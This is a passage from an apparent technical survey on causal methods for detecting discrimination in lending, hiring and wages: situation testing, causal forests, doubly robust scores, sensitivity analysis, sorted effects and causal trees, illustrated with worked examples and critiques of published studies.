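Alvarez and Ruggieri also tested both methods on the records of 21,790 law school applicants. They invented the admission rule, which used only grades and test scores and admitted 2.3% of applicants. The table gives the number of people flagged with *k* = 15 and a threshold of zero, with the number of statistically significant cases in brackets.

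| Data and attribute | People tested | Situation testing | Counterfactual version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated loans, sex | Women | 55 (44) | 288 (272) |
| Law school, race | Non-white applicants | 33 (28) | 256 (244) |
| Law school, sex | Women | 77 (57) | 78 (43) |
| Law school, race and sex together | Non-white women | 14 (14) | 130 (130) |

Situation testing holds salary or grades constant, while the counterfactual version includes the influence of sex or race on them. Because the two methods measure different things, the larger numbers in the last column are not evidence that the counterfactual version is more sensitive. For sex in the law school data, the two methods flagged almost the same number of women, and the counterfactual version found fewer significant cases.

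The last row treats being a non-white woman as a single attribute. When Alvarez and Ruggieri instead required a disadvantage by race and a separate disadvantage by sex, the counterfactual version flagged 8 non-white women rather than 130. Most of the 130 showed a large gap when compared by race but almost no gap when compared by sex, so they failed the second requirement. EU law recognizes claims based on several separate grounds but not on their intersection, and Alvarez and Ruggieri see the result as support for legal scholars who criticize this.

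Because the bank data are simulated, the method's answers for individual women can be checked. When Alvarez and Ruggieri added each complainant and her counterfactual to their respective groups, the method flagged 420 women. The bank would have approved 376 of them if they had been men. The other 44 would have received the same decision, but their neighbours' decisions differed. Alvarez and Ruggieri count these 44 cases as possible discrimination because a pattern among similar people can matter in court, but the flags are wrong as estimates of the effect on the women themselves.

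The counterfactual version uses equations to supply information missing from the records, so it gives a single answer for each woman instead of a range. Alvarez and Ruggieri assume that the variables have no hidden common causes, that no variable influences itself through a loop, and that the unexplained part of each variable is added to its predicted value. They say that no such model is the one true description, and they want the people involved in a case to agree on the equations. But agreement would not make the equations correct, and a bank has an obvious reason to dispute any that assign a disadvantage to being a woman. Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that their test can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy" because it assumes that sex or race affects the inputs. They present a flagged case as initial evidence, which the bank could still answer by showing a business need for its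 criteria.

### Causal forests

The distance used in situation testing gives every column equal weight, so an irrelevant column counts as much as a career gap. A causal forest instead learns from the data which characteristics the effect varies with. *Estimating Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Psychiatry* (Sverdrup, Petukhova and Wager, 2024) explains the method for medical treatments, and an auditor can use it with the sensitive attribute as the treatment.

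The first step is to remove what the other characteristics predict about the attribute and the outcome. The algorithm estimates the probability *e*(*x*) that an applicant with characteristics *x* is a woman, and the approval rate *m*(*x*) for such applicants, women and men together. It then subtracts these predictions from the actual values:

$$\tilde A_i = A_i - e(X_i), \qquad \tilde Y_i = Y_i - m(X_i)$$

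If older applicants are more often men and more often approved, for example, this step keeps the influence of age from looking like an effect of sex. Within any set of applicants, the algorithm estimates the effect as the slope of the adjusted outcome on the adjusted attribute:

$$\hat\tau = \frac{\sum_i \tilde A_i \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde A_i^2}$$

Among the 1,000 applicants with a career gap, half are women and the overall approval rate is 55%. Each woman therefore has an adjusted attribute of 0.5 and each man −0.5. An approval has an adjusted outcome of 0.45 and a refusal −0.55. The numerator is −25 and the denominator is 250, so the estimate is −0.10, or −10 percentage points. The same calculation for applicants without a gap gives +10 percentage points.

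The second step is to grow a decision tree. The algorithm tries many ways of splitting the applicants in two, such as under and over 40 or with and without a career gap, and keeps the split with the largest difference in estimated effect between the two sides. It then repeats this on each side. In the hiring example, splitting on the career gap separates applicants with an estimated effect of −10 from those with an estimated effect of +10. An ordinary random forest chooses splits by differences in the outcome itself, so it would gain nothing from this split, because both sides have an approval rate of 55%.

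One tree can give readable groups, but small changes in the data may greatly change its splits. The third step therefore grows many trees on different random samples of the records. To estimate the effect for one applicant, the algorithm weights every other applicant by how often the two end up in the same final branch, then recalculates the slope with those weights. The estimate is thus an average over people who resemble the applicant in the ways that seem to matter for the effect.

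That average is a conditional average effect, not an individual one, even when software prints it beside one person's name. In the hiring example, a perfect forest would estimate −10 points for every applicant with a career gap. The estimate also depends on which columns the auditor includes. Adding the professional certificate leaves the effect at −10 points for all of them, but adding another column could show that some lose 20 points and others lose none.

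Sverdrup and colleagues warn that estimates for individuals are very uncertain, and recommend checking them through broader averages and on data the forest has not used. They illustrate what the approach can find with studies of hospitalizing suicidal emergency patients. Several found no average effect on later suicidal behaviour, but a later one identified some patients whom hospitalization helped and others whom it harmed.

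### Doubly robust scores

To measure the average effect in a group, an auditor could average the forest's estimates for its members, but any errors in the forest would carry over. A doubly robust score uses each person's actual outcome to correct the prediction:

$$\Gamma_i = \hat\mu(X_i,1) - \hat\mu(X_i,0) + \frac{A_i\,(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i,1))}{\hat e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-A_i)\,(Y_i - \hat\mu(X_i,0))}{1-\hat e(X_i)}$$

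The first two terms are the predicted effect. The third term applies only to women and the fourth only to men. Each adjusts for the difference between the person's actual and predicted outcome. Dividing by the probability of being a woman or a man makes each person stand in for similar people of the other sex.

Suppose a model misses the effect and predicts a 55% approval rate for both women and men with a career gap, which gives a predicted effect of zero. Half the applicants are women, so an approved woman's score is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9 and a refused woman's is −0.55 / 0.5 = −1.1. The employer approves half the women, so their scores average −0.10. An approved man's score is −0.9 and a refused man's is 1.1. Because the employer approves 60% of the men, their scores also average −0.10, and the corrections recover the true effect of −10 points.

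They would have done so with any outcome predictions, because the probability of being a woman was right. Conversely, if the outcome predictions are right, a wrong probability does no harm, since the actual outcomes differ from the predictions only by chance. The method is therefore called doubly robust. If both models are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too, and neither model can correct for a confounder that is missing from the data. Analysts usually fit the models on one part of the records and calculate scores for another, because a model that has memorized a person's outcome can distort that person's score.

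A single score is weak evidence of how the attribute affected one person. The approved woman's 0.9 doesn't mean that being a woman helped her. Scores are useful only when averaged over a group, and the average becomes more precise as the group grows.

### Poor overlap and small minorities

The divisions in the formula make the estimate unreliable when nearly everyone with certain characteristics has the same value of the attribute. If 20 of 1,000 applicants in one occupation are women, the probability of being a woman is 0.02, and each woman's correction is multiplied by 50. A different decision about one of them would change the estimated effect for the whole occupation by five percentage points. If there were no women, the estimate would depend entirely on the model's prediction of how the employer would treat them.

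Unlike hidden confounding, an auditor can detect poor overlap in the data by looking for people whose estimated probabilities are near 0 or 1. The auditor can exclude these people, but the audit may then miss the places where the attribute matters most, such as an occupation that almost no women enter. The auditor should therefore describe who was excluded.

Adding columns to the data makes this trade-off harder. More information about applicants can remove confounding and narrow the bounds on individual harm. But details such as neighbourhood, school and first name may together almost reveal a person's race, leaving few similar people of another race to compare them with.

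A small minority limits precision even when overlap is good. If 50% of women and 60% of men are approved, the estimated effect has a standard error of about 3 percentage points with 500 women and 500 men, but about 7 points with 50 women and 950 men. Situation testing has the same difficulty. Non-white applicants made up 16% of the law school data and women 44%, so Alvarez and Ruggieri had fewer potential neighbours when testing for race than for sex.

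Many statistical models compensate for sparse data about one person by using data from other people. Bi and colleagues describe models that move the estimate for a unit towards the population average, and move it further when there is less information about that unit. This makes the estimates more stable but can hide a real difference in a small minority. An audit that finds similar effects for a minority and everyone else may have had too few records of the minority to detect a difference.

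### How much hidden confounding could change the result

None of these methods can show that the data include every confounder. A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how strong a missing one would have to be to change the conclusion. One common measure is the E-value, which *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains for a ratio *RR* between the rates of two groups, with the larger rate on top:

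$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

For applicants with a career gap, the ratio is 60/50 = 1.2, so the E-value is 1.69. After accounting for the recorded characteristics, a hidden factor could explain the whole difference in approval rates if it were 1.69 times as common among men as among women and made approval 1.69 times as likely. A factor for which both associations were weaker could not explain the whole difference.

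For effect-based discovery, the more important question is whether hidden confounding could create differences between groups. Mathur, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *E-values for effect heterogeneity and approximations for causal interaction*, point out that this can happen when its severity varies from group to group. If the hidden factor has the same influence on women and men, the bias in each group is:

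$$\text{bias} = (\text{share of women with the factor} - \text{share of men with it}) \times \text{effect of the factor on approval}$$

Suppose sex has no effect on anyone, but a personal recommendation, which the data leave out, raises the approval rate by 40 points. Among applicants with a career gap, 25% of women and 50% of men have a recommendation, so being a woman appears to lower the approval rate by 10 points. Among those without a gap, the percentages are reversed, and being a woman appears to raise the rate by 10 points. The recommendations cause the entire sign reversal. If the share with a recommendation were 25 points lower for women than for men in both groups, both estimates would be −10 points. The auditor would then wrongly report discrimination, but would not report a difference between the groups.

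Searching for groups can therefore help or hurt. *A subgroup-aware scoring approach to the study of effect modification* (2024) notes that a large effect is generally harder to explain away by hidden confounding than a small one. If the attribute strongly affects some people, finding them gives an auditor better evidence than the average effect would. But *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) cautions that a search also favours groups with large biases. Even when there is no effect, the result for the selected group can look more robust than the result for the whole population. A high E-value for a discovered group is thus weaker evidence than the same value for a group chosen in advance.

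A small amount of confounding can be enough to eliminate an estimated effect. In an analysis of a software product's release, *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) reports that a hidden factor could reduce the estimated effect to zero by explaining 1.31% of the remaining variation in both the treatment and the outcome. Comparisons of fixed demographic groups can be similarly fragile. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman (2024) examined common fairness measures on 14 standard datasets with three kinds of classifier and found that even minor biases in the data could overturn the assessments.

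To judge whether a given amount of confounding is plausible, researchers compare it with the influence of a characteristic they recorded. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024) did this in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, which examines whether doctors gave Paxlovid, a COVID-19 drug, equally often to Black, white and Asian patients who would have died without it. Nobody can identify those patients once some have taken the drug, so Byun and colleagues used records that predate it to estimate the risk of death.

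Doctors may also have seen signs of risk that the records omit. Byun and colleagues represented this with a number γ, which limits how much treatment rates can differ between patients who would die without the drug and patients with the same records who would survive. At γ = 1 the rates are equal, and at γ = 1.11 one can be up to 11% higher than the other. The finding that Black patients were treated less often than white patients held up to γ = 1.11, and the corresponding finding for Black and Asian patients held up to γ = 1.21. When the researchers treated diabetes as if it were missing from the records, its influence corresponded to γ = 1.09.

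Byun and colleagues correctly conclude that a hidden factor would have to matter more than diabetes to explain the disparities, though not much more for the disparity between Black and white patients. Because deaths were so rare, the data could not establish any disparity without a limit on γ.

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel (2023) calculated similar ranges for direct, indirect and spurious effects in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*. In simulated data with a hidden confounder, they trained one model to remove all three effects, assuming there was no hidden confounder. Its direct effect still had an average range of 0.05 to 0.06, compared with 0.06 to 0.14 for an ordinary model. For a model trained to allow for hidden confounding, the range was 0.00 to 0.01. The ranges contained the true effects only when the researchers allowed for enough confounding, and the amount needed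 is unknown in real data.

An auditor can apply the same kind of comparison to discovered groups by leaving out a recorded characteristic, such as education, and re-estimating the effects. If this changes the difference between two groups from 20 points to 16, a hidden factor would need about five times the influence of education to account for the full 20 points. If the original difference were only 3 points, a factor no more influential than education could account for all of it.

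## Grouping people by the size and sign of their estimated effect

Once an auditor has an estimated effect for every applicant, the simplest way to form groups is to divide the applicants by that number alone. The auditor can fix the cut-offs, for example by grouping everyone with an estimate below −5 percentage points, or fix the group sizes, for example by taking the tenth of applicants with the lowest estimates and the tenth with the highest. Either way, the auditor looks at who is in each group only afterwards.

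### Bins with fixed cut-offs

Kohankhaki and colleagues used cut-offs on two datasets. In Adult, a set of 1994 US census records, the outcome is an income above $50,000. In the other, a set of 466,566 mortgage records from Washington State in 2016, the outcome is acceptance. They analysed the mortgages twice, first comparing white applicants with everyone else and then Asian applicants with everyone else. The table shows the parts of each observed gap, in percentage points. A positive number means an advantage for white people in the first two rows and for non-Asian applicants in the third.

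| Comparison | Observed gap | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, white and non-white | 10.4 | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.7 |
| Mortgages, white and non-white | 4.1 | 5.5 | −0.5 | −0.9 |
| Mortgages, non-Asian and Asian | 0.5 | 3.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |

The last row shows the near-cancellation described earlier. The split depends on how the researchers classified the variables. For the mortgages, they treated income and loan amount as mediators and the type of loan as a confounder. If lenders steer applicants of different races towards different loans, the type of loan is also a mediator, and part of the effect they counted as spurious is indirect.

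Kohankhaki and colleagues then used a causal forest to estimate the direct effect of race for each person, and divided people into four bins by that estimate. The table gives the cut-offs and the observed gap between the races within each bin, in percentage points.

| Bin | Estimated effect, Adult | Estimated effect, mortgages | Gap, Adult | Gap, mortgages (white) | Gap, mortgages (Asian) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
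| 1 | below −1 | below −0.5 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 to 1 | −0.5 to 2.5 | 9 | −2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 to 5 | 2.5 to 7 | 12 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | above 5 | above 7 | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In Adult, the first bin consists largely of people with some college education who work for private employers, often in craft and repair jobs. Managers and professionals are the largest groups in the fourth bin. In the mortgage comparison of white and non-white applicants, everyone in the first bin is a man with a conventional loan, while more than a third of the people in the fourth are women. An auditor who started from a list of demographic groups would probably not have tried these combinations.

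Kohankhaki and colleagues argue that people in the same bin are alike except for their race, as if race had been assigned at random. If that were true, the observed gap in each bin would be a good estimate of the effect of race there. But in the first bin, the estimated effects favour non-white or Asian people, while the observed gaps favour the comparison group by 3 to 5 points in all three analyses. Either the people in that bin differ in more than race, or the negative estimates are wrong.

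For Adult, the first explanation is plausible, because most of the overall gap is indirect or spurious. It is less convincing for the mortgages, where the indirect and spurious parts are small on average, although they could be larger within a bin. Loan purpose may be one cause. The study does not list it as a confounder or mediator, and in the second bin of the white and non-white comparison, 64% of white applicants were refinancing, compared with 50% of non-white applicants.

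The researchers chose the cut-offs after looking at the distribution of the estimates, aiming for similar cut-offs across datasets and similar effects within each bin. The mortgage cut-offs are asymmetric around zero. An estimated effect of 2 points in favour of white applicants falls in the same bin as no effect, while an effect of 0.6 points in favour of non-white applicants falls in the first bin. Bi and colleagues warn that cut points can be unstable and that people on either side of one may be much alike. An auditor can check for instability by moving the cut-offs and seeing whether the description of each bin changes.

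A bigger problem is that the study did not re-estimate any bin's effect on records that were not used to form the bins. It set aside a fifth of the records, but only to test a classifier. The cut-offs therefore describe the estimates in each bin and may not describe the true effects. Suppose race had the same direct effect of 1.5 points on everyone in Adult, and the estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points. About 11% of people would land in the first bin and 4% in the fourth, and an auditor would see a sign reversal that did not exist.

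### Classifier errors in the bins

Kohankhaki and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict who had a high income or an accepted mortgage. In all three analyses it was least accurate in the fourth bin, where the estimated effects were largest. They interpret this as a sign that the classifier is unfair to people whom race affects strongly.

There is a simpler explanation. A classifier usually makes more mistakes when the outcomes in a group are evenly split, whether or not race matters. The study does not give the share of people with a high income in each bin, but it follows from three measures that the study does give. One is accuracy. The others are recall, the share of actual high earners whom the classifier finds, and precision, the share of its high-income predictions that are right:

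$$\text{share} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{(1-\text{recall}) + \text{recall}\times(1/\text{precision}-1)}$$

The numerator is errors per person and the denominator is errors per high earner. In the fourth bin, accuracy is 0.74, recall 0.71 and precision 0.76, so the share is 0.26 / 0.51, or about half. The same calculation for the other bins gives this table.

| Adult bin | Share with a high income | Accuracy of the classifier | Accuracy of always guessing the commoner outcome |
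|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 40% | 77% | 60% |
| 2 | about 13% | 93% | 87% |
| 3 | about 25% | 87% | 75% |
| 4 | about 50% | 74% | 50% |

Accuracy falls steadily as the outcomes become more evenly split. The classifier's improvement over simple guessing is largest in the fourth bin, at about 24 points, and smallest in the second, at 6. The mortgage data follow a similar pattern. Lenders accepted about 80% of applications in the second bin but just over 60% in the fourth. Effects measured in percentage points also tend to be larger where outcomes are evenly split, as explained below, so the large effects and the frequent errors could have the same cause.

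Debelak's FairTree, which separates systematic bias from variance, would be better suited than accuracy alone to finding unfair errors. Differences between races within a bin are also more informative. In the fourth mortgage bin, the classifier's recall was 9 points lower for non-white applicants than for white ones, meaning that among applicants whom lenders had accepted, it more often predicted a refusal for those who were non-white. The gap between Asian and other applicants was 8 points, but the paper is inconsistent about which group it favoured.

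Adult's first bin had by far the largest gaps between the races, at 29 points for accuracy, 27 for recall and 50 for precision. These gaps may be based on very few people. The study reports that 57.7% of the non-white people in this bin had some college education, 53.8% worked in craft and repair, 3.8% had a master's degree and 1.9% worked in the least common occupation. The smallest group that could produce these percentages has 52 people, with 30, 28, 2 and 1 in these categories, respectively. The percentages for the fourth bin similarly suggest 53 non-white people.

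These counts are inferred from rounded percentages, and a multiple of 52 would also fit. But if the full dataset has 52 non-white people, the test set had only about ten, and a single prediction would change their accuracy by about ten points.

### Sorted effects and classification analysis

The cut-offs in a binned analysis determine what counts as a large effect, but leave the size of the groups to the data. Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and Luo (2018), in *The Sorted Effects Method*, do the opposite. They estimate an effect Δ(*x*) for each person from a regression model and sort the people by it. The sorted effect at *u* is the value that a share *u* of the population falls at or below:

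$$\Delta^*(u) = \inf\{\delta : P(\Delta(X) \le \delta) \ge u\}$$

Δ\*(0.5) is the median effect, and Δ\*(0.9) is the effect that only a tenth of people exceed. A plot of Δ\*(*u*) against *u* shows the whole range of effects, which an average would hide. The auditor can sort everyone by effect, or only a subgroup such as women.

The second part of the method, classification analysis, compares the average characteristics of the people at the two ends of the ranking. The auditor puts everyone with an effect above Δ\*(0.9) in the "most affected" group and everyone with an effect below Δ\*(0.1) in the "least affected" group. These names can mislead when effects have different signs. If being recorded as a woman raises some people's chance of approval by 10 points and lowers others' by 10, the people it harms count as "least affected". An auditor who expects effects of both signs should instead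 call the groups "most harmed" and "most helped".

Chernozhukov and colleagues measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They randomly reweight or resample the records, refit the model and sort the new estimates, and repeat this 500 times. The bootstrap also reveals a bias, because errors spread the estimates out, so the lowest tend to be too low and the highest too high. In simulations based on wage data, bands that should have contained the entire true curve 90% of the time did so only 80% of the time. Correcting for the bias raised this to 98%, so the corrected bands were somewhat wider than necessary.

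The theory behind these bands assumes that the effect varies smoothly with people's characteristics and is not flat anywhere. This assumption fails if everyone has the same effect, so although the bands show how uncertain the range of effects is, they are not a test of whether the effects differ at all.

### The gender wage gap

Chernozhukov and colleagues applied the method to a 2015 US survey of 32,523 white, non-Hispanic full-time employees. Overall, women earned 23% less than men, and they earned about 20% less than men with the same marital status, education, region, occupation, industry and potential experience. The estimated gap ranged from 40% for some women to −6.5% for others, who earned more than comparable men.

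A second model also accounted for each person's wage rank among workers with the same characteristics, and its gaps ranged from 54% to −14%. The table compares the tenth of women with the largest gaps to the tenth with the smallest.

| Characteristic | Most affected tenth | Least affected tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 87% | 28% |
| Never married | 4% | 52% |
| Average potential experience | 26 years | 13 years |
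| High school as highest education | 30% | 8% |
| Management and professional jobs | 38% | 67% |
| Sales and office jobs | 42% | 19% |

All these differences remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The gaps also varied widely among married women and among never-married women, two groups an auditor could have compared from the start. They ranged from about 60% to nothing for married women, and from about 40% to an advantage of 20% for women who had never married.

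The pattern may partly come from how Chernozhukov and colleagues measured experience. They had no work histories, so they calculated potential experience from age and years of schooling. A 50-year-old woman who spent ten years at home with children counts as having the same experience as a man of the same age and schooling who worked throughout. Such breaks are probably most common among older married women, who have the largest wage gaps. The researchers suggest that the least affected women may be more focused on their careers, but the data can't separate this explanation from the effects of missing work histories or employers' treatment of married women. They call their estimates "predictive effects" and leave open whether the effects are causal.

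It is also hard to tell which women belong in each tenth. Using a simpler model, Chernozhukov and colleagues calculated a 90% confidence set for each group, which includes every woman whom the data cannot rule out as a member. The set for the most affected tenth contained 23% of the women, and the set for the least affected tenth contained 19%.

Smaller groups are harder to describe precisely. Chen, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2019) analysed the same survey in *SortedEffects*, which introduces software for the method, using groups of 5% and a somewhat different model. They estimated that 56% of the most affected women worked in sales and office jobs, with a standard error of 14 points, compared with 4 points for the most affected tenth. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which women belong in the group. If that were known, the standard error would be about 2 points, because 5%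 of the women is about 700 people.

### Mortgage refusals in Boston

The other main application uses data on 2,380 people who applied for mortgages in Boston in 1990, of whom 2,041 were white and 339 Black. Lenders refused 28% of the Black applicants and 9% of the white ones. Unlike the Washington State records, these data include credit history.

Chernozhukov and colleagues used a logistic regression, which models the odds of refusal, meaning the probability of refusal divided by the probability of approval. With *A* = 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for a white one, and *w* for the applicant's finances and other characteristics, the model is:

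$$\log\frac{P(\text{refusal})}{1-P(\text{refusal})} = \alpha + \beta A + \gamma^\top w$$

For each applicant, they predicted the probability of refusal as a Black person and as a white person and took the difference. Being Black raised the predicted probability by 5.3 percentage points on average, and by between 0 and 15 points depending on the applicant. With the bias correction, Chen and colleagues found an average of 5.1 points, with a 90% confidence interval from 2.1 to 8.1, and a range across applicants from 0 to 14 points.

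| Characteristic | Most affected tenth (above 11 points) | Least affected tenth (below 1.8 points) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused a mortgage | 44% | 11% |
| Black | 37% | 7% |
| Average consumer credit score (1 is best, 6 worst) | 4.6 | 1.3 |
| Public record of credit problems | 45% | 5% |
| Average ratio of debt payments to income | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Single | 59% | 11% |
| Self-employed | 18% | 5% |
| Refused mortgage insurance | 1% | 6% |

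Of the roughly 238 people in the "most affected" tenth, about 150 are white and benefited from it. The other 88 or so are Black. An auditor who wants to know who was harmed should sort only the Black applicants.

Because the model has only one coefficient for race and no interactions between race and other variables, it treats being Black as multiplying everyone's odds of refusal by the same number, *e*<sup>β</sup>. All the variation in the table between 0 and 15 points comes from converting odds into probabilities. The table would therefore show the largest effect for single people with poor credit even if lenders did not discriminate most against them.

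### How the size of an effect depends on the scale

Suppose being Black doubles the odds of refusal for everyone. An applicant with a 5% chance of refusal as a white person has odds of 5/95. Doubling them gives 10/95, which is a probability of 9.5%. For an applicant with a 40% chance, the odds go from 40/60 to 80/60, and the probability rises to 57.1%.

| Refusal rate if white | Refusal rate if Black | Difference | Ratio of refusal rates | Ratio of approval rates | Ratio of odds |
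|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 points | 1.90 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 40% | 57.1% | 17.1 points | 1.43 | 0.71 | 2 |

The second kind of applicant is worse affected if the effect is measured as a difference or as a ratio of approval rates, which is 0.71 and fails the four-fifths test. The first kind is worse affected if the effect is measured as a ratio of refusal rates. If it is measured by the odds, race affects both equally. Which applicants are "most affected" therefore depends on the choice of measure, which an auditor may make without noticing. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) explains that an effect that is the same for everyone as a difference varies as a ratio, and vice versa.

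The direction of an effect does not depend on the scale. If being recorded as a woman raises the approval rate in one group and lowers it in another, it does so on all of these scales. A sign reversal is therefore stronger evidence of a real difference between groups than a difference in size, provided the effects are well estimated.

The scale explains nearly everything about who is in the Boston groups. If being Black multiplies the odds of refusal by θ, the effect on someone whose refusal rate as a white person is *p* is:

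$$\Delta(p) = \frac{\theta p}{1-p+\theta p} - p$$

This is close to zero when *p* is near 0 or 1, and its largest possible value is (√θ − 1)/(√θ + 1). A maximum of 15 points implies that θ is about 1.8. At that value, an effect above 11 points means the applicant's predicted refusal rate as a white person was between roughly 19% and 70%. An effect below 1.8 points means that rate was below about 2% or above about 96%. The most affected tenth are simply the applicants whose prospects were most uncertain, and the table lists what made them uncertain.

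This would also explain the odd result for mortgage insurance. Being refused insurance presumably makes a mortgage refusal almost certain, so race can't change the outcome much. These applicants therefore end up in the least affected group, alongside people with excellent credit. However, the difference between 1% and 6% is small enough to be due to chance.

Sorting by the estimated effect of another characteristic, such as being self-employed, would have picked out much the same people. To learn whether lenders treated race differently for people with poor credit, the researchers would have needed a model in which the effect of race on the odds could vary with credit history. A causal forest does not assume a logistic curve, but it has the same problem. It is used to find differences in effect measured in percentage points, and the effect in percentage points does vary between people even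 if being Black doubles everyone's odds of refusal.

The same thing could have happened in Adult, where the bin with the largest estimated effects is split almost evenly between high and low incomes. That would not explain the first bin, where about 40% have a high income but the estimated effects are negative. If those estimates are right, race affects these people in a different direction, and changing the scale would not remove that difference.

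### Who is affected and who is treated differently

The large effects estimated for people near a decision threshold can be real rather than a statistical illusion. Suppose a lender approves applicants with a score of 600 or more, but first deducts 20 points from every Black applicant. People who would score from 600 to 619 as white applicants are then certain to be refused if they are Black, and race has no effect on the decision for anyone else. An effect-based audit would find exactly this group.

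But the lender applies the same deduction to everyone who is Black. An investigator who concluded that the lender singled out people with scores from 600 to 619 would misunderstand the rule. The group would also change if the lender raised its threshold to 700, even if the deduction stayed the same. The difference in percentage points shows where the discrimination changes decisions, but the auditor needs other evidence to find out how the lender discriminates.

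There is a good case for measuring harm with differences. In the doubling example, race causes about 17 extra refusals per 100 applicants of the second kind and 4 or 5 per 100 of the first. An auditor who wants to prevent as many wrongful refusals as possible should start with the second kind, although the odds ratio is the same for both. *Comparing methods to assess treatment effect heterogeneity in general parametric regression models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) mentions that some researchers consider the difference the most relevant scale for public health for this sort of reason, and adds that it can be defined without choosing a statistical model.

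Differences are also easier to combine across groups than odds ratios. In an example that Chen, Sun and colleagues take from US drug regulators, a new drug raises the response rate from 33.3% to 80% in one half of the patients and from 4% to 25% in the other. The odds ratio is 8 in each half but only 4.8 for all patients together. The overall difference, 34 percentage points, is the average of the differences in the two halves, 47 and 21. An auditor who merges or splits groups can therefore compare their differences directly, whereas regrouping alone can change an odds ratio.

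Odds ratios are more useful for judging whether a lender treats race or sex differently in different groups. In the earlier northern lender example, being a woman lowered the approval rate by 10 points for applicants with a clean credit record and by 20 points for those with a missed payment. It multiplied the odds of approval by 0.58 in the first group and by 0.38 in the second. On both scales, sex has a larger effect for applicants with a missed payment, so the shape of the logistic curve does not explain the difference.

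Plečko (2024), in *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis*, checks this formally by adding an interaction term to the decomposition of a gap and testing whether it is zero. The term measures how far the direct, indirect and spurious effects depend on one another. For the northern lender, the direct effect was −15 points with the men's credit records and −12 points with the women's. The interaction is the difference of +3 points, which makes the parts add up (−15 + 12 + 3 = 0). Plečko also defines such terms for log probabilities and log odds. In a model like the one for Boston, an auditor would find an interaction between race and credit history in percentage points but none in log odds.

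Both answers are valid because they address different questions. The auditor can report each group's estimated outcome rates under both values of the sensitive attribute, such as 40% and 57.1%, instead of only the 17-point difference. Readers can then calculate the other measures and see whether a group stands out because race or sex is given more weight there or because its members were close to being refused anyway.

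## Searching directly for groups that can be described by a rule

An auditor who sorts people into bins or tenths by a number still has to work out who they are. A rule such as "aged 45 to 70 with 12 to 14 years of education", from Xu and Vreeken's *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, describes the group from the start. People who fit this rule earn about as much as everyone else, but the men and women among them have clearly different incomes. An employer can use such a rule to look for the step that treats these people differently, and a regulator can check it against next year's records without the model that produced the scores.

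Athey and Imbens (2015) make a similar case for rules in medicine in *Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects*. Physicians have to remember and apply treatment guidelines, so a few groups with one estimate each can be more useful to them than a separate estimate for every patient. Like bins, though, rules have sharp cutoffs that can put nearly identical people in different groups.

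### Fitting a tree to estimated effects

The simplest way to get a rule is to look for characteristics that predict the individual estimates. Virtual Twins, which Foster, Taylor and Ruberg introduced for clinical trials in 2011, works this way. As *Do machine learning methods lead to similar individualized treatment rules* (2023) explains, a random forest first predicts each person's outcome with and without the treatment, as if the person had a twin in the other group. The analyst marks everyone whose predicted difference exceeds a threshold, then fits an ordinary decision tree to predict who is marked. The branches that lead to marked people form the rule.

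*A serious game for children with Attention Deficit Hyperactivity Disorder* used Virtual Twins to find out which children benefited most from a computer game meant to improve their planning skills. The resulting group of 73 included all 26 girls and the 47 boys with a hyperactivity score below 17.5 and a score of at least 1 for symptoms of conduct disorder. The estimated effect was 2.17 points in this group and 0.65 points among all the children. The 2.17 is probably too high, because it comes from the same children whose results produced the rule. A clinician could apply the rule with two questionnaires.

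The tree describes the forest's estimates, including their errors. If the forest wrongly predicts larger effects for older applicants, the tree will produce a simple rule about age, and a close fit to the estimates doesn't show that they are right. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *Learning Subgroups with Maximum Treatment Effects Without Causal Heuristics* that this approach replaces the search for one group with the harder problem of estimating the effect accurately for every person.

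### Splitting on differences in effect

Athey and Imbens's causal trees skip the individual estimates. The algorithm compares ways of dividing people into branches and scores each division by the effects it estimates in the branches. For *N* applicants, of whom a share *p* are women, the score is:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat\tau_i^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{N}\sum_{\text{branches}}\left(\frac{S^2_{\text{women}}}{p}+\frac{S^2_{\text{men}}}{1-p}\right)$$

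Here τ̂<sub>i</sub> is the estimated effect in applicant *i*'s branch, and the *S*² terms are the variances of women's and men's outcomes in a branch. The first term rewards branches with different effects. The second penalizes noise, which usually grows with the number of branches.

In the hiring pool of 2,000 applicants, the estimated effect is zero before any split, so the first term is zero. After a split on career gaps, the estimated effects are −10 and +10 points, so the first term is 0.1² = 0.01. The penalty rises by less, from about 0.001 to 0.002, so the algorithm makes the split. With fewer than about 194 applicants, the penalty would rise by more than 0.01, and the algorithm would not split the pool even if its estimates were exactly right.

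A split can also improve the score by making the outcomes within each branch more uniform, since that lowers the variances. Athey and Imbens note that this can happen even when the effect is the same in both branches. An auditor should therefore compare the effects in neighbouring branches before reporting them as different groups. Athey and Imbens also assume that the attribute does not influence the characteristics used for splitting. If those include mediators such as income, the tree finds differences in direct effects.

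"Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects" recommends "honest" estimation, which means building the tree on one half of the data and estimating the effects in its branches on the other half. In the paper's simulations, 90% confidence intervals from honest trees contained the true effect about 90% of the time. Intervals from trees that used the same data for both steps contained it less often.

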